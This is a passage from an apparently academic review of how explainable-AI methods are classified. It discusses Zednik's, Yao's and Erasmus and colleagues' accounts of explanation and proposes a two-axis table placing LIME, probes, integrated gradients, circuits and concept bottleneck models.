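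A clerk who enters the data mostly needs to know what the network does. Applicants and regulators want to know why, and engineers want to know how and sometimes where. Zednik's "why" concerns the network's surroundings, so it differs from the "why" in Gilpin and colleagues' definition of processing. A heatmap of a wolf picture shows which pixels mattered, which answers in detail what the network does. It also helps answer why, but only if someone recognises the highlighted pixels as snow.

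Zednik uses representation methods to answer the "how" question. In one of his examples, Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that read sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. If a network works out each bracket as it closes, it should hold −1 after reading the 3. If it instead keeps a running total, flipping signs where necessary, it should hold 6, from 5 − 2 + 3. Probes on the networks' activations fitted the running total better.

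Gilpin and colleagues would compare a probe to an inspection of a program's data structures. Yet probing after every symbol gives something much closer to an execution trace than LIME does, because the probes, which explain representation, give evidence about intermediate steps, while LIME only relates inputs to outputs. Gilpin and colleagues' comparison therefore nearly reverses the two classes in this case. The probes still don't prove that a network uses its running total. Zednik concedes that it is unclear how to use them to change a network's behaviour, though Elazar and colleagues later did so by deleting the directions that their probes relied on.

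Zednik's questions are a good guide for choosing a method but a poor basis for classifying methods, because different people can use the same heatmap to answer different questions.

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, adds a social level to Marr's three and distinguishes four kinds of explanation:

| Kind | What it should achieve |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Find what in the model led to a particular output |
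| Expectation | Show what the model can be relied on to do in general |
| Explication | Make an output understandable to a particular person |
| Role | Justify using the model for this job at all |

Yao sorts explanations by how people should judge them. An explication can succeed even if what an applicant comes to understand is false, so it needs to be based on an accurate diagnostic explanation. Diagnostics aren't enough on their own either. A flight recorder shows the state of an aeroplane before a crash, but investigators must also look at the crew, the maintenance and the regulations. Yao therefore wants people to call salience maps, LIME and Shapley values "AI model diagnostics", so that nobody gives them too much authority.

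This advice is more useful to a regulator than to someone studying a network's units. A unit's label describes part of the mechanism, but on its own it doesn't explain any particular output or show much about what the model will generally do. Role explanations are largely about the institution that uses the network.

### Whether networks need their own kinds of explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that researchers have reinvented the wheel. Philosophers of science already have well-developed accounts of explanation, and four of them apply to neural networks as they would to anything else. The paper's example is a network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms:

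- A *deductive-nomological* explanation deduces a result from laws and facts. The weights, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class, serve as laws, and the numbers in the image serve as facts.
- An *inductive-statistical* explanation makes a result probable. Details of the training explain why the network's ratings are likely to be accurate.
- A *causal-mechanical* explanation follows causes, here the signals that pass from layer to layer.
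- A *new mechanist* explanation describes parts and their activities, here the units and layers and what each one does.

Extra units and weights make all of these explanations longer and harder to understand, but they remain explanations. Understanding depends partly on the person. Erasmus and colleagues define *interpretation* as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. On this view, LIME interprets an existing explanation by approximating the network only in the area around one input.

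The disagreement with Gilpin and colleagues is partly about wording, because they also accept that a full list of a network's operations and parameters is a complete explanation, though not one that people can understand.

The new mechanist account is a greater challenge to the classification. On this account, an explanation must describe both the parts and what they do, so a list of what each unit contains is incomplete, and so is an account of how inputs affect outputs that mentions no parts. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues along these lines that researchers should uncover the functional organisation of the whole system, because safety requires it. But many people need only part of such an explanation. A developer who wants to reuse a layer needs to know what it contains, and an applicant who was refused a loan needs to know what would have changed the decision.

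### Two axes instead of three classes

Gilpin and colleagues defend their scheme by arguing that methods for the same general problem may answer very different questions. In the toy wolf network, a probe detects the collar with perfect accuracy, while integrated gradients gives the collar a score of 0. Both results are correct, because h3 encodes the collar but the network's output doesn't depend on it. Anyone who thought both methods measured what the network "pays attention to" would wrongly conclude that one of them was broken.

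The usual distinctions don't prevent this kind of mistake. According to *GFGE* (2026), researchers still commonly sort methods by whether they are intrinsic or post hoc, local or global, and specific to one type of model or not. A probe and one of DeepRED's decision trees are both post hoc, global and specific to neural networks, but the probe describes a layer and the tree imitates the network's output.

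The scheme can keep this advantage and lose the overlap if its third class becomes a second axis, for how an explanation is produced. Schwalbe and Finzel already treat the two separately. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) likewise makes the object one of four axes, beside intent, presentation and methodology, though its object axis also includes the distinction between local and global. Here are ten methods on two axes:

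| What the method explains | From inputs and outputs alone | From the trained network's internals | By the model's own design or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An output | LIME | Integrated gradients | Chain of thought |
| What a component contains | None | Probes; network dissection | Disentangled representations |
| Both | None | TCAV; rule extraction from single neurons; circuits | Concept bottleneck models |

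The classification now has a place for TCAV, neuron-level rules and circuits, and it no longer lists self-explaining models as an alternative to the classes defined by what an explanation is about. Two cells are empty because nobody can discover what a component contains from inputs and outputs alone. Networks with the same outputs can have different units, as the h and g networks do.

Methods in the same row may be comparable. LIME, integrated gradients and a chain of thought are all meant to explain an output, so one can test which of them reveals that a hint changed a model's answer. Comparing a probe's accuracy with a decision tree's fidelity would make no sense, because the two methods explain different things.

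Two methods in the same cell can still answer different questions. Plain gradients and integrated gradients, for example, would share a cell although they measure different things. The table also doesn't show how far to trust a method. Speith suggests adding fidelity to the model as a dimension, which would matter most where the stakes are high.

The classification also has no row for explanations of how a model came to be the way it is. Sheh and Monteath complained in 2018 that the field had largely forgotten such explanations. A salience map could show that Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier relied on snow, but someone would have to look at the training photographs to learn why it did and how to fix it.
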